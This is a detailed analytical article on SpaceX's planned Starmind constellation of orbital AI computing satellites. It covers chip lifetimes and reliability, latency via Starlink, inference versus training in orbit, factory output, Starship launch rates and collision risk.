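Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. Rubin's peak of 50 petaflops is five times its predecessor's, according to SiliconANGLE, but Rubin also uses more power, and real programs gain less than the peak figures suggest. Nvidia plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027. If Nvidia and SpaceX keep to their schedules, the first Starmind satellites will launch with chips that are already a generation old.

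Suppose computing per watt doubles every two years. After five years, a new satellite with the same power would do 5.7 times as much work as an old one whose chips all still worked. If the old satellite had lost 38% of its GPUs, the new one would do about nine times as much. By this measure, improvements in chips would reduce an old satellite's relative value much more than chip failures would.

SpaceX would still have good reason to keep an old satellite running as long as its answers earned more than the cost of controlling it. A data center on the ground retires working chips partly because newer ones could make better use of the electricity and space. A satellite's sunlight is free, and nobody can install newer chips on board to use its power. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, was still earning money in commercial data centers five years later, so there is a market for old chips doing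 simpler work.

The main disadvantage of orbit is that replacing the chips means replacing the whole satellite, including its solar array and radiator, and paying for another launch. A ground operator can keep its building, power lines and cooling, all of which can outlast several generations of chips. A satellite that lasted ten years would be less useful than it sounds, because its chips would be earning very little by the end. Five years is a reasonable compromise if replacement satellites are cheap.

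### The figures that would show success

The most useful measure is the share of GPU-hours that a satellite delivers. A satellite with 72 GPUs has about 631,000 GPU-hours in a year. If it lost chips at Meta's 9% annual rate and had no other problems, it would deliver 95% of those hours in its first year. That figure would fall by about 4% if SpaceX pauses the processors in the Earth's shadow. A first-year result above 90% would mean that the computer was working about as well in orbit as on the ground. A result below 80% would point to a problem that SpaceX should fix before mass production.

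One satellite has too few GPUs to establish a failure rate. At 9% a year, it would lose six or seven in its first year, but chance could easily make that three or ten. Ten satellites would lose about 65, enough to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its true value. SpaceX should also say how many failures were permanent and whether any disabled a whole blade.

Occasional restarts would take up little of a satellite's computing time. If each GPU had three uncorrectable memory errors a year, a satellite would have one about every 41 hours. If each error stopped the whole computer for ten minutes, the satellite would lose only 0.4% of its time, or 2.4% if each stop lasted an hour. More than one restart a day, or recoveries that need an engineer on the ground, would be a bad sign for a constellation of thousands of satellites. Mapping where the errors occur would help identify their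 cause, because errors caused by radiation should cluster over the South Atlantic and near the poles.

Errors that nobody notices are the most important to measure. SpaceX could regularly run a calculation with a known result on each GPU and compare every bit of the output with that of an identical machine on the ground. A satellite would pass if its rate of wrong results, over at least a year that includes a strong solar storm, is no higher than customers already accept from a ground data center.

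## Connecting the satellites and choosing their work

A Starmind satellite is useful only if requests reach it and answers come back quickly enough. SpaceX plans to send both through Starlink, using lasers between satellites and radio between satellites and the ground. The distances involved suit some AI work well but make other work nearly impossible.

### One request, there and back

Suppose someone in Chicago asks a chatbot a question at noon. A Starlink dish sends the request by radio to a Starlink satellite about 550 kilometers up. If that satellite is 40 degrees above the horizon, it is about 810 kilometers from the dish.

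The length of the next leg depends on the time of day. AI1's orbit follows the line between day and night, so the satellites come closest to Chicago around sunrise and sunset. At noon, the nearest part of the orbit is roughly 5,000 kilometers away, near the Arctic. Lasers carry the request there from one Starlink satellite to the next, and the path is about 5,500 kilometers long at that height. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, which gives these times:

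| Leg | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dish to Starlink satellite | 810 km | 2.7 ms |
| Starlink satellite to AI1 | 5,500 km | 18.3 ms |
| AI1 to Starlink satellite | 5,500 km | 18.3 ms |
| Starlink satellite to dish | 810 km | 2.7 ms |
| Round trip | 12,620 km | 42 ms |

In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculated delays from 5.4 milliseconds for a user directly under the orbit to about 80 for one on the equator at noon or midnight. A user without a Starlink dish could reach a ground station by optical fiber, which would raise the upper figure to about 150 milliseconds. These figures exclude detours, queues and processing along the way. Early users may also wait longer because, with only a few prototypes flying, the nearest one could be on the far side of the Earth.

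Running the model takes much longer than the trip to orbit. At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes three seconds. The model must first read the prompt, which would take about 0.6 seconds for 8,000 tokens, based on the ground benchmark that Troch and colleagues use. The trip to orbit would therefore add about 1% to the Chicago user's wait. Few people would notice even if detours and queues tripled that delay. The answer would start later, but its tokens would still arrive at the rate the model produces them.

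Signal delay adds up when a job needs repeated exchanges with Earth. An AI agent that calls programs on Earth 500 times, waiting for each result, would lose 21 seconds to signal travel. That matters little in a job that takes an hour, but a robot that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds could not depend on Starmind.

### Why answering is easier than training

Whether the chips running a model can be on different satellites depends on how much data they have to exchange and how often. AI1's 72 GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough for one satellite to run a model with 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 5 terabytes, leaving plenty of room for users' conversations.

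The links between satellites are far slower than those inside one. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the Google study that also reported the radiation tests. SpaceX calls AI1's links "high-bandwidth" but gives no speed. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) assumes that a rack on the ground has 72 outgoing links of 100 gigabytes a second each, which together carry almost 100 times as much as six Starlink lasers.

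A laser link running at 100 gigabits per second is fast enough to send a trained model. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter is 500 gigabytes and takes 40 seconds to send. Each satellite could pass the model to the next, and SpaceX would need to repeat the transfer only when it updated the model.

Training requires much more traffic. In the usual method, each rack holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. All the racks then average their corrections before the next step. Van Berkel allows 12 bytes per parameter for this exchange, or 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A single laser would need 16 minutes to send that much.

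A large group of satellites would have many lasers working at once. Van Berkel imagines 8,000 satellites in a cube-shaped grid, with 800 links crossing the middle and carrying 10 terabytes a second in total. Each step processes a million tokens and takes about six operations per parameter per token. At a realistic speed for 8,000 racks, the times are:

computing: 6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²¹ per second) = 0.003 seconds

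exchanging: 12 terabytes ÷ 10 terabytes per second = 1.2 seconds

The chips would be idle nearly all the time. The same exchange would take about 0.4 milliseconds on the ground. Van Berkel concludes that training a leading model in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much, but calls the figure a rough indication.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic. A million tokens is a small batch for so many racks, and Meta used batches of up to 16 million to train its largest Llama 3 model. With a batch that size, the exchange would take 25 times as long as the computing instead of 400 times. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method is also an alternative to averaging after every step, though Van Berkel sees no obvious one. It lets groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. DiLoCo worked well in its original tests, but they used small models and only eight groups. Ground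 data centers can also use larger batches and DiLoCo, so orbit would still be at a disadvantage.

Some inference services also split a model's work between racks, and Troch and colleagues studied two ways of doing this in orbit. In one, a satellite processes the prompt and sends the intermediate results, called a KV cache, to another satellite that generates the answer. For an 8,000-token prompt, the cache is about 3 gigabytes, which takes a quarter of a second to send at 100 gigabits a second. Putting the satellites 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 3 milliseconds.

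The other method divides each layer of the model between satellites, so every token requires dozens of round trips. With a 94-layer model and satellites 100 kilometers apart, signal travel alone takes 63 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 16 tokens a second. Neighbors in SpaceX's full example layout would be four kilometers apart, which would reduce the travel time to about 2.5 milliseconds. That might be tolerable with faster lasers, but the early constellation will be much sparser.

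### Google's satellites in close formation

Google's Suncatcher project would avoid much of this delay by flying its satellites close together. Its example cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central point, in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 kilometers. Neighboring satellites would fly 100 to 200 meters apart and exchange about 10 terabits a second, 100 times as much as a Starlink laser carries.

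Flying close together makes this possible because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so a telescope at half the distance collects four times as much light. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would send 24 colors of light through one telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits a second. Below about five kilometers, they could also send several beams side by side. In a bench test with off-the-shelf parts, they reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction, which is well short of the target but eight times Starlink's speed.

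Holding the formation should take little fuel. Each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit with the same period, so the cluster would stretch and shrink twice per orbit and return to its original shape. The Earth's bulge would slowly distort the pattern, but the researchers calculate that a small adjustment to the cluster's shape would keep this drift below 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center.

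A similar formation of 81 AI1s would have 5,832 GPUs and use almost 10 megawatts for computing. SpaceX could train medium-sized models on it, or spread one very demanding model over several satellites. In van Berkel's much larger grid, 10-terabit links would cut the exchange from 1.2 seconds to 12 milliseconds, but messages would still pass through many satellites. Van Berkel considers even ten years optimistic for training leading models in orbit at a competitive cost.

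AI1 is awkward to fly in a tight cluster because it is 70 meters across. Two satellites with their centers 100 meters apart could have only 30 meters between their wingtips. A steering fault could cause a collision, and the debris could hit the rest of the cluster. SpaceX could fly them farther apart, since Google calculated that a 10-centimeter telescope could still carry 16 beams at 320 meters. SpaceX would also need many clusters around the orbit to stay close to users.

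Flying the satellites in close formation would add risk and bring little benefit for chatbots. SpaceX's plan for separate satellites is better for inference, and SpaceX can keep training on the ground.

### Traffic and weather on the way down

Text uses very little of a link's capacity. An answer generated at 100 tokens a second takes about 3 kilobits a second. Even if addressing and formatting made it 50 times larger, a Starlink satellite with 10 gigabits a second to spare could deliver more than 60,000 answers at once. The same capacity would carry only 2,000 streams of generated video at 5 megabits a second each. Starlink's internet customers also need that capacity.

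*Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 320 computing satellites serving five million simultaneous users through a separate communications constellation. Each computing satellite carried a rack of Nvidia's previous-generation chips and ran a model with 70 billion parameters. Most users received text fast enough for a chat. The simulation overstated computing speed because it ignored the time that chips spend fetching data from memory, but it also overstated delivery delays because it added the trip to the ground to every token.

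The links between Starmind and Starlink may fill up sooner. A million Starmind satellites would outnumber today's Starlink satellites by about 90 to one, and each Starlink satellite can connect to only a handful of others by laser. Most AI1s would therefore have to send their results through other AI1s. If 90 of them shared one 100-gigabit-per-second laser link, each would get about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is enough for a lot of text but not for large files.

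Clouds block lasers, but Starmind's lasers will stay above the weather. Starlink's radio signals pass through clouds, though heavy rain weakens them. SpaceX could add laser stations on the ground if radio became too crowded. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a NASA experiment sent 200 gigabits a second from orbit to the ground by laser in 2023. SpaceX would need stations in several climates so that clouds rarely blocked all of them at once. If four stations were each cloudy 40% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be blocked 2.6% of the time.

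### Which jobs belong in orbit

Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, propose a method for deciding where a computing job should run. They rate each location from 0 to 1 on criteria such as delay, reliability, energy, cost, availability of links and how much the job reduces the data to be sent. The overall score is:

U = Σwᵢsᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ − λ(1 − φ)

Here sᵢ is the rating on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. φ is the share of the total weight carried by criteria that have data, and λ sets the penalty for missing data. A location that breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum delay, is excluded whatever its score.

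Their training example gives a ground data center 0.784 and an orbital cluster 0.675, with a mixture of the two far behind at 0.352. The inputs are hypothetical, so the result says little about real costs. The main criteria also leave out traffic between chips, which is the biggest obstacle to training in orbit. With that added, the criteria suggest this order for Starmind:

| Rank | Job | Delay it can tolerate | Traffic between satellites | Main drawback |
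|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch processing | Hours | Almost none | Cheap alternatives on the ground |
| 2 | Chatbot answers | About a second | Almost none | Needs a reliable connection |
| 3 | Satellite imagery | Minutes to hours | Little | Small market |
| 4 | Long-running agents | Depends on the tools | Some | Frequent contact with Earth |
| 5 | Training large models | Very little between chips | Enormous | Chips wait for data |

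Batch processing, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, comes first because it can pause while a satellite is in the Earth's shadow or start again after a chip error. Its customers have the least reason to care where the work happens, so SpaceX would have to attract them with lower prices.

Processing satellite imagery is the strongest case for computing in orbit. An Earth-observation satellite can produce 1 to 2 terabytes of images a day, but in an example from Wang and colleagues, the radio downlink carries only 220 megabits a second. At that rate, sending everything would take 10 to 20 hours a day, far more time than the satellite spends over its ground stations. With a 100-gigabit laser, it could send 2 terabytes to an AI1 in under three minutes, and the AI1 would send down only the findings.

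But there isn't much of this work. If 200 such satellites each produced 2 terabytes a day, their combined output would average 37 gigabits a second, less than one Starlink laser can carry. The satellites would also need laser terminals, and many can do some of the analysis themselves. Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth every day, already flies small Nvidia computers on its Pelican satellites, according to Nvidia.

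Agents rank lower because they often need files and programs on Earth. They also build up a long working history, which a satellite could lose if it overheated or restarted. *AI Infrastructure in Space* describes recovering this state as a central problem, based on experience with a model in orbit. SpaceX could move an agent before a planned pause. The cache for 32,000 tokens is 12.6 gigabytes in the benchmark that Troch and colleagues use, and a 100-gigabit-per-second laser could transfer it in about a second.

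Security can rule out a job that otherwise suits orbit. Thummala and Falco list export controls, rules on where data may go and missing support for encryption keys as examples of absolute bars. SpaceX can encrypt a request on its way up, but the satellite ordinarily has to decrypt it to run the model. The satellite therefore has to store keys, which SpaceX must be able to replace remotely if someone steals them. Being in orbit protects the drives from physical theft, but it also prevents technicians from unplugging a hacked satellite. Banks and hospitals would probably want an outside audit before sending private records to the satellites.

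### What the companies promise, and who has signed up

SpaceX describes Starmind as low-cost AI computing "for Earth". Nvidia gives two uses for the Kyber Galaxy computer. The first is taking on inference work from the ground, which Nvidia justifies by saying that token use has grown more than 35-fold this year. The second is analyzing Earth-observation data near its source, including for disaster response and climate monitoring.

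TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* describes the second use, analyzing images in space, as more concrete than general inference. The reason for analyzing images where they are taken is easier to explain, but of the two uses, only general inference could occupy thousands of satellites.

TechSpot reports that SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named for Kyber Galaxy. Planet Labs appears in Nvidia's announcement because it is adopting GeoNeMo, software tools for analyzing geographic data, but this does not commit the company to renting computing in orbit.

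Until an outside customer commits, SpaceX could run batch jobs and some chats from Grok on the satellites and the rest in ground data centers. This would give SpaceX steady work for testing, but it would be weak evidence of demand, because SpaceX can send its own work to orbit even when running it on the ground is cheaper.

### A test with a paying customer

The best evidence would be an outside customer paying for work done in orbit under a contract that sets its speed and reliability. For a chatbot, a reasonable standard would be that 99% of answers begin at most 150 milliseconds later than they would from the same computer on the ground, which allows for the distance and some queuing. The service should also be available 99.9% of the time over a year, including the season when satellites pass through the Earth's shadow, which allows less than nine hours of downtime.

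SpaceX should report what share of requests the satellites answered. A ground data center could take over whenever a satellite failed, so reliable service for customers would be little evidence that Starmind works.

Customers could check part of this themselves by timing short test messages. If AI1s along the day-night line were answering requests from Chicago, the travel time would be about 5 milliseconds near sunrise and sunset and about 40 milliseconds around noon and midnight. With enough messages, this daily pattern should stand out from ordinary network delays. A data center on the ground would not normally produce it.

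## Building and launching the satellites

Starmind needs a factory that can make thousands of AI1 satellites and a rocket that can launch them several times a day. SpaceX has begun enlarging the factory. The rocket, Starship, flew four times between January and early December 2026. It reached orbit on two of those flights and has not yet carried an AI1.

### The Gigasat factory

SpaceX intends to build the satellites in Bastrop County, Texas, just east of Austin, where it already makes terminals for Starlink customers. The expanded site, called Gigasat, is to have more than 11 million square feet of floor space (about one square kilometer) on over 1,000 acres, according to Bloomberg, and will include several buildings for making solar panels. The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026) says it would be a million square feet larger than Tesla's nearby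 Gigafactory.

SpaceX's first production target is 1 gigawatt of computing a year by late 2027, Uko reported in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026). If this figure refers to average power, SpaceX would need to build about 8,300 satellites a year, or one every 63 minutes. Musk also said that 100 gigawatts might be possible by 2030. If he meant annual output, SpaceX would be building about 830,000 satellites a year, equal to most of its licensed constellation.

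In mid-August, Jin (2026) reported in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* that SpaceX was working on a new year-long phase of the Bastrop expansion. That schedule would leave only a few months to install machinery and start production before the end of 2027. Most of Gigasat is probably still to come, because Jin describes a multimillion-dollar plan, whereas 11 million square feet at $200 per square foot would cost $2.2 billion.

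SpaceX has more experience building and launching satellites than anyone else. It launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025 and has about 11,000 in orbit, as Wall notes in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). But Gigasat's first target is nearly three times as many satellites a year as SpaceX launched in 2025. Their total mass would be about ten times as great, because each AI1 weighs 2.1 tons, while the 2025 Starlinks weighed about 600 kilograms each.

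Musk argues that an AI satellite is "the easier one to design" because it lacks Starlink's complicated antennas. AI1 does lack them, but it adds pumped coolant, folding radiators and a half-ton computer, all of which need testing. If each computer ran at full power for three weeks before launch, a factory making 23 satellites a day would have about 480 computers running at once, drawing 72 megawatts, nearly as much as a typical AI data center.

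If satellites last five years, keeping a million in orbit means building 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. This is comparable to a car plant's output by number and weight, so factories can produce at this scale. Supplying the parts would be harder, because each year's satellites would need 120 square kilometers of solar panels and 14.4 million GPUs.

### The announced dates

SpaceX and Musk have given several dates, and not all of them are for the same thing:

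| When (2026) | Where the date comes from | Target |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Musk's video | 1 GW of satellites a year by late 2027, perhaps 100 GW by 2030 |
| June | Press reports of SpaceX's plan | Prototypes in early 2027, volume production toward the end of the year |
| By early July | SpaceX's Starmind page | "Thousands" of satellites, starting "as soon as late 2027" |
| August 12 | Press report | Launches from early 2027, 10 GW by the end of that year |
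| August 24 | Musk on X | Nvidia computer in orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale" in 2028 |

OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* presents the August 24 post as moving the launch earlier, and Techstrong.it says that SpaceX had previously indicated 2028. But compared with the prototypes planned for early 2027, the new date is a delay of more than half a year.

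Both dates could be right if the first prototypes fly without Nvidia's computer and test only the solar array, radiator and lasers. Musk's post gives a date for the "space-optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 system", and Outlook Business' *SpaceX to put Nvidia AI chips in orbit* also refers to the first AI satellites with Nvidia technology.

*SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Васин, 2026) gives a figure of 10 gigawatts, which is not believable as the amount in orbit by the end of 2027. It would take about 83,000 satellites, or ten years of output at Gigasat's first target rate. The phrase "significant scale" has no number attached. A thousand AI1s would be a remarkable achievement for a new satellite, but their combined 120 megawatts would only slightly exceed the power of one typical AI data center on the ground.

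SpaceX's recent forecasts for Starship have been optimistic. On August 4, Musk planned the next flight for late August and wanted the launch tower to catch the rocket, according to *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)* (Wall, 2026). The flight took place on September 28 without a catch attempt. In November 2024, Starbase's general manager, Kathy Lueders, hoped for as many as 25 Starship launches in 2025, but SpaceX made five. Given this record, the first Nvidia-equipped AI1 seems more likely in 2028 than in late 2027.

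### Starship's flights in 2026

Starship is 124 meters tall, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026), and has two stages. The lower stage, a booster called Super Heavy, uses 33 engines to lift the rocket and is meant to fly back to the launch tower within minutes. The upper stage, called the ship, carries its satellites to orbit, releases them and returns later. Mechanical arms on the tower are supposed to catch both stages so that SpaceX can check, stack and fly them again.

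| Flight | Date | Payload | Ship | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | 20 dummy satellites, 2 modified Starlinks | Just short of orbit, soft splashdown | Hit the sea at high speed |
| 13 | July 24 | 20 Starlink V3s | Just short of orbit, soft splashdown | Hit the sea at high speed |
| 14 | September 28 | 26 Starlink V3s | Orbit, soft splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 15 | November 13–14 | 26 Starlink V3s | Orbit, caught by the tower | Controlled splashdown |

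Flight 12 introduced the current version of the rocket, also called V3. The ship lost an engine on the way up but still reached its planned path. Too few of the booster's engines restarted for its return. The FAA closed its investigation in time for a July flight, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026).

Flight 13 carried the first real Starlink V3 satellites on the suborbital path described in Spaceflight Now's preview, *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). The satellites burned up as planned. The Next Web's *Starship came home in one piece* reports that the ship survived splashdown, which gave SpaceX a look at an undamaged heat shield, but that the booster again failed to restart enough engines.

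On Flight 14, Starship entered orbit for the first time, even though one of the ship's engines shut down early, and released all 26 satellites. Because of the engine problem, SpaceX brought the ship down after about three hours instead of the planned ten (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*).

Flight 15 completed that test. After releasing its satellites, the ship coasted, restarted one engine to leave orbit, flipped upright over the launch site and was caught by the tower's arms, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). It made 14 orbits in 22 and a half hours. A ship has to wait for the Earth's rotation to bring the launch site back under its path, so even one that works perfectly can't fly many times a day.

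The booster was also supposed to return to the tower. Wall reports a low-fuel alarm, while Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, writes that the booster's guidance system detected that it was out of position and sent it to the Gulf. Both could be true, since a booster that cuts its return burn short to save fuel will also be off course. SpaceX was still investigating in mid-November. It plans to launch Flight 16 on December 16 at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be a shorter gap than the previous ones of 63, 66 and 46 days.

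### Payload and reuse so far

The heaviest load Starship has put in orbit is 26 Starlink V3 satellites, about 44 tons. SpaceX chose that load, and the rocket may be able to carry more. SpaceX designed Starship V3 to carry over 100 tons with both stages reused, and Musk has spoken of 200 tons for a later version.

Sun-synchronous orbits will reduce those figures. A rocket launching eastward from Texas gains about 0.4 kilometers per second from the Earth's rotation, while one launching toward the poles does not. Overall, reaching a near-polar orbit takes about 0.5 kilometers per second more. Suppose the ship and its landing fuel weigh 180 tons, and the ship burns 1,600 tons of propellant and can carry 100 tons eastward. By the standard rocket equation, the extra speed would require cutting about 40 tons, all of it from the payload because the ship itself gets no lighter. That would leave room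 for 28 AI1s instead of 47.

SpaceX's smaller rocket, Falcon 9, has a milder form of the same problem. It carried 24 Starlink satellites from California on August 4 (Wall 2026, *SpaceX launches Starlink satellites on 90th Falcon 9 flight of the year*), compared with the 28 or 29 it usually carries from Florida.

SpaceX has caught one ship and three boosters. The boosters, caught on Flights 5, 7 and 8, were all older versions, and none of the four V3 boosters has come back to the tower. Two of the older boosters flew a second time, after 131 and 221 days, but no ship has flown twice.

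SpaceX must therefore do much more than catch a ship to reuse it quickly. NASA's space shuttles returned from orbit 133 times, as Smith notes, but the shortest time between two launches of the same shuttle was 54 days, partly because technicians had to inspect and repair its heat shield. Starship's tiles face the same heat. If they need weeks of work after every flight, SpaceX will need far more ships than it plans.

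SpaceX's record of reusing Falcon 9 boosters is the best reason to expect progress on reusing Starship. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimates that 529 of 630 Falcon booster flights used a booster that had flown before, and SpaceX has reflown one in as little as nine days. But Falcon 9 discards its upper stage, so it has given SpaceX no experience reusing an upper stage, which is the hardest part of Starship to reuse.

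### How many launches Starmind needs

At 2.1 tons each, a million AI1s would weigh 2.1 million tons, and launching them would take about 21,000 flights carrying 100 tons each. The FCC's schedule is busiest in its last two years, from November 2038 to November 2040, when the constellation has to grow from 500,000 satellites to a million. That would take about 15 flights a day.

SpaceX has not published how many folded AI1s fit in Starship. It has talked of about 60 Starlink V3s per flight, which would weigh roughly 100 tons. AI1 has about 2.4 times as much solar array as the estimate for a V3, plus a large radiator, so the cargo bay could fill up before the rocket reaches its weight limit. The table includes a case in which each AI1 takes up twice as much room as a V3:

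| Assumption | Satellites per flight | Flights for a million | Flights a day, 2038–2040 | Flights a day to replace them every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 tons, as flown so far | 21 | 47,600 | 33 | 26 |
| 100 tons | 47 | 21,300 | 15 | 12 |
| 100 tons, with bulky satellites | 30 | 33,300 | 23 | 18 |
| 100 tons, with 5-ton satellites | 20 | 50,000 | 34 | 27 |
| 200 tons | 95 | 10,500 | 7 | 6 |

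The last row assumes a bigger cargo bay as well as a stronger rocket. With room for only 60 satellites, a 200-ton Starship would still need about 16,700 flights. If half the satellites went to sun-synchronous orbits at 28 per flight and the other half went eastward at 47, the total would be about 28,500 flights.

SpaceX would also begin replacing satellites before the constellation was complete. If it launched 100,000 satellites in the two years before the November 2035 deadline, they would reach the end of their five-year lives between 2038 and 2040. At 47 satellites per flight, replacing them would raise the launch rate from 15 flights a day to between 17 and 18.

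Fifteen flights a day is about 5,500 a year. The world made roughly 330 orbital launch attempts in 2025, based on PitchBook's estimate that SpaceX's 170 launch attempts were 52% of the total. Starship has been flying about once every two months.

Musk wants much more than 15 launches a day. Wall reports a target of 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, slightly more than one an hour. At 47 satellites per launch, SpaceX could put the entire constellation in orbit in a little over two years. That rate would add only about 56 gigawatts of computing a year, so SpaceX would also need the larger rocket to reach its goal of 100 gigawatts a year.

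Starship's launch rate would have to grow almost sevenfold every year to go from five flights in 2026 to 10,000 in 2030. Falcon 9's launch rate grew by an average of 37% a year, from 7 launches in 2015 to 165 in 2025, the fastest expansion of a large rocket in decades. On August 4, Musk also predicted that Starship would fly at least once a day in about a year. Even that rate looks out of reach by August 2027, but it would be enough to launch about 17,000 AI1s a year, twice Gigasat's first target.

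### Pads, propellant and approvals

All four flights in 2026 used the same pad at Starbase, SpaceX's site in South Texas. At one launch a day from each pad, 15 flights a day would need 15 pads, plus spares to cover repairs and bad weather. Smith lists two more sites, Kennedy Space Center in Florida and a newly announced site in Vermilion Parish, Louisiana. In October, *'Things are going super well at 39A'* (Wall, 2026) put the first Florida launch perhaps a few months away. All three sites are on coasts exposed to hurricanes. At 15 flights a day, closing all three for a week would delay about 100 launches.

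The number of rockets depends on how quickly each can fly again:

rockets needed = flights per day × days between flights of the same rocket

If each ship flew once a week, 15 flights a day would require about 105 ships. Starship's fastest booster reuse took 131 days, and at that rate SpaceX would need almost 2,000 boosters.

**Propellant** is easier to find than to deliver. Each flight burns roughly 1,100 tons of liquid methane and 4,100 tons of liquid oxygen. Natural gas is mostly methane, and fifteen flights a day would use less than 1% of US production. They would need about 60,000 tons of oxygen a day, around twice the output of the oxygen plants at Shell's Pearl complex in Qatar, which are among the largest in the world. Separating that much oxygen from air and chilling it would take more than a gigawatt of electricity.

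Trucks could not deliver propellant fast enough. At 20 tons per load, one flight takes about 260 truckloads, so 15 flights a day would take almost 4,000. SpaceX would have to use pipelines and make the oxygen next to the pads. This may explain part of Louisiana's appeal, since Vermilion Parish contains the Henry Hub, one of the main junctions in the American gas pipeline network.

**Launch approvals** would limit Starmind much sooner. Agencies have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year: 25 from Starbase, 44 from Pad 39A at Kennedy and 76 from another Florida complex. If every one carried 47 Starmind satellites, SpaceX could launch about 6,800 a year, fewer than Gigasat is supposed to make. If each satellite lasted five years, that rate would sustain a constellation of about 34,000.

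Starmind will have to share Starship with SpaceX's other projects. SpaceX wants to launch 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites, which are too large for its Falcon rockets. It also has a contract to land NASA's astronauts on the Moon, and each landing will need several refueling flights. Starlink launches have already begun to move from Falcon to Starship. November was the first month in four years in which SpaceX launched no Starlinks on Falcon 9, as Wall reports in *A vision of the future* (2026). The only new Starlinks that month were the 26 launched on Starship.

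More launches would also mean more sonic booms. Each flight produces one when the booster returns and another when the ship does, so 15 flights a day would produce 30. People near the launch sites would probably object long before SpaceX reached that launch rate, and the FAA has to consider their objections.

Accidents could be even more disruptive. At 15 flights a day, Starship would have a failure about every ten weeks even if only one flight in a thousand failed, an excellent record for a new rocket. Grounding Starship for a month after each failure would delay roughly 450 flights and 21,000 satellites each time. SpaceX would need regulators to treat a lost rocket more like an airline accident, after which other aircraft of the same type usually keep flying during the investigation. Regulators are unlikely to agree to this before Starship has made thousands of safe flights.

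### Measuring progress

SpaceX's factory needs to finish about 700 satellites a month to reach 1 gigawatt a year. The company's half-yearly reports to the FCC will count satellites in orbit but not finished ones still on the ground. A large gap between the number built and the number in orbit would mean that Starship was delaying the project.

One useful early sign of progress on the rocket would be the same booster and ship flying together twice within a month. Another would be SpaceX putting at least 28 AI1s into a sun-synchronous orbit on one flight and recovering both stages. At 28 satellites per flight, launching a gigawatt a year would take about 300 flights, or 180 if Starship could carry 47 satellites to that orbit. Both figures exceed the number of flights Falcon 9 made in 2025.

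With five-year lifetimes, only satellites launched after November 2030 would still count toward the 100,000 at the 2035 deadline. Launching that many would take about 2,100 Starship flights carrying 47 satellites each. If Starship's launch rate grew by 37% a year, as Falcon 9's did, SpaceX would need about 200 Starmind flights in the first year of that period and more than 700 in the last.

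## Avoiding collisions and disposing of old satellites

At full size, Starmind would have a million satellites, about 65 times as many as are now working in orbit. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a review for the Secure World Foundation, put the current number at just over 15,000 in May. SpaceX would have to steer its satellites clear of each other, other operators' spacecraft and debris, then remove each one after about five years.

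SpaceX (2026) provided several of the figures needed to judge the risk in a May 29 letter answering questions from the FCC. The letter lists each satellite's mass as 3,000 kilograms and its total area as about 800 square meters, including the solar array and radiator. That mass is about 40% more than the 2.1 tons that AI1's published specifications imply, so Starmind may need more launches than the lighter figure suggests.

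The letter also adds two groups of about 100,000 satellites each to the four in SpaceX's earlier layout. The new groups are below 600 kilometers, lower than the other four, and SpaceX will start there. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) points out that the six groups total 1,198,120 satellites, although SpaceX gives the total as a million.

### Why the sunniest orbits are the most crowded

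There is a lot of room between 500 and 1,000 kilometers up, but every operator that wants near-constant sunlight has to follow the same line between day and night. Shi and Christensen list three other American companies that want to put satellites in sun-synchronous orbits at overlapping altitudes: Starcloud (88,000), Blue Origin (up to 51,600) and Cowboy Space (20,000). Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites, which monitor ships and sea ice by radar, already use a dawn-dusk orbit at about 600 kilometers.

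A satellite can follow this line in either direction, flying north on the sunrise side of the Earth or on the sunset side. Boley and colleagues infer that SpaceX would use both directions, forming two sets of rings that cross like an X above the equator. Satellites would pass each other there almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers per second. Neighboring shells are only about two kilometers apart in altitude, so each satellite has to hold its altitude precisely.

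### How satellites avoid each other

Radars and telescopes track objects larger than about 10 centimeters. Software predicts their paths for the next few days, along with the likely error in each prediction. When two paths come close, it calculates the chance of a collision. If that exceeds a set threshold, one of the satellites changes its speed slightly. A change of one centimeter per second, made half a day ahead, moves a satellite about 1.3 kilometers along its orbit.

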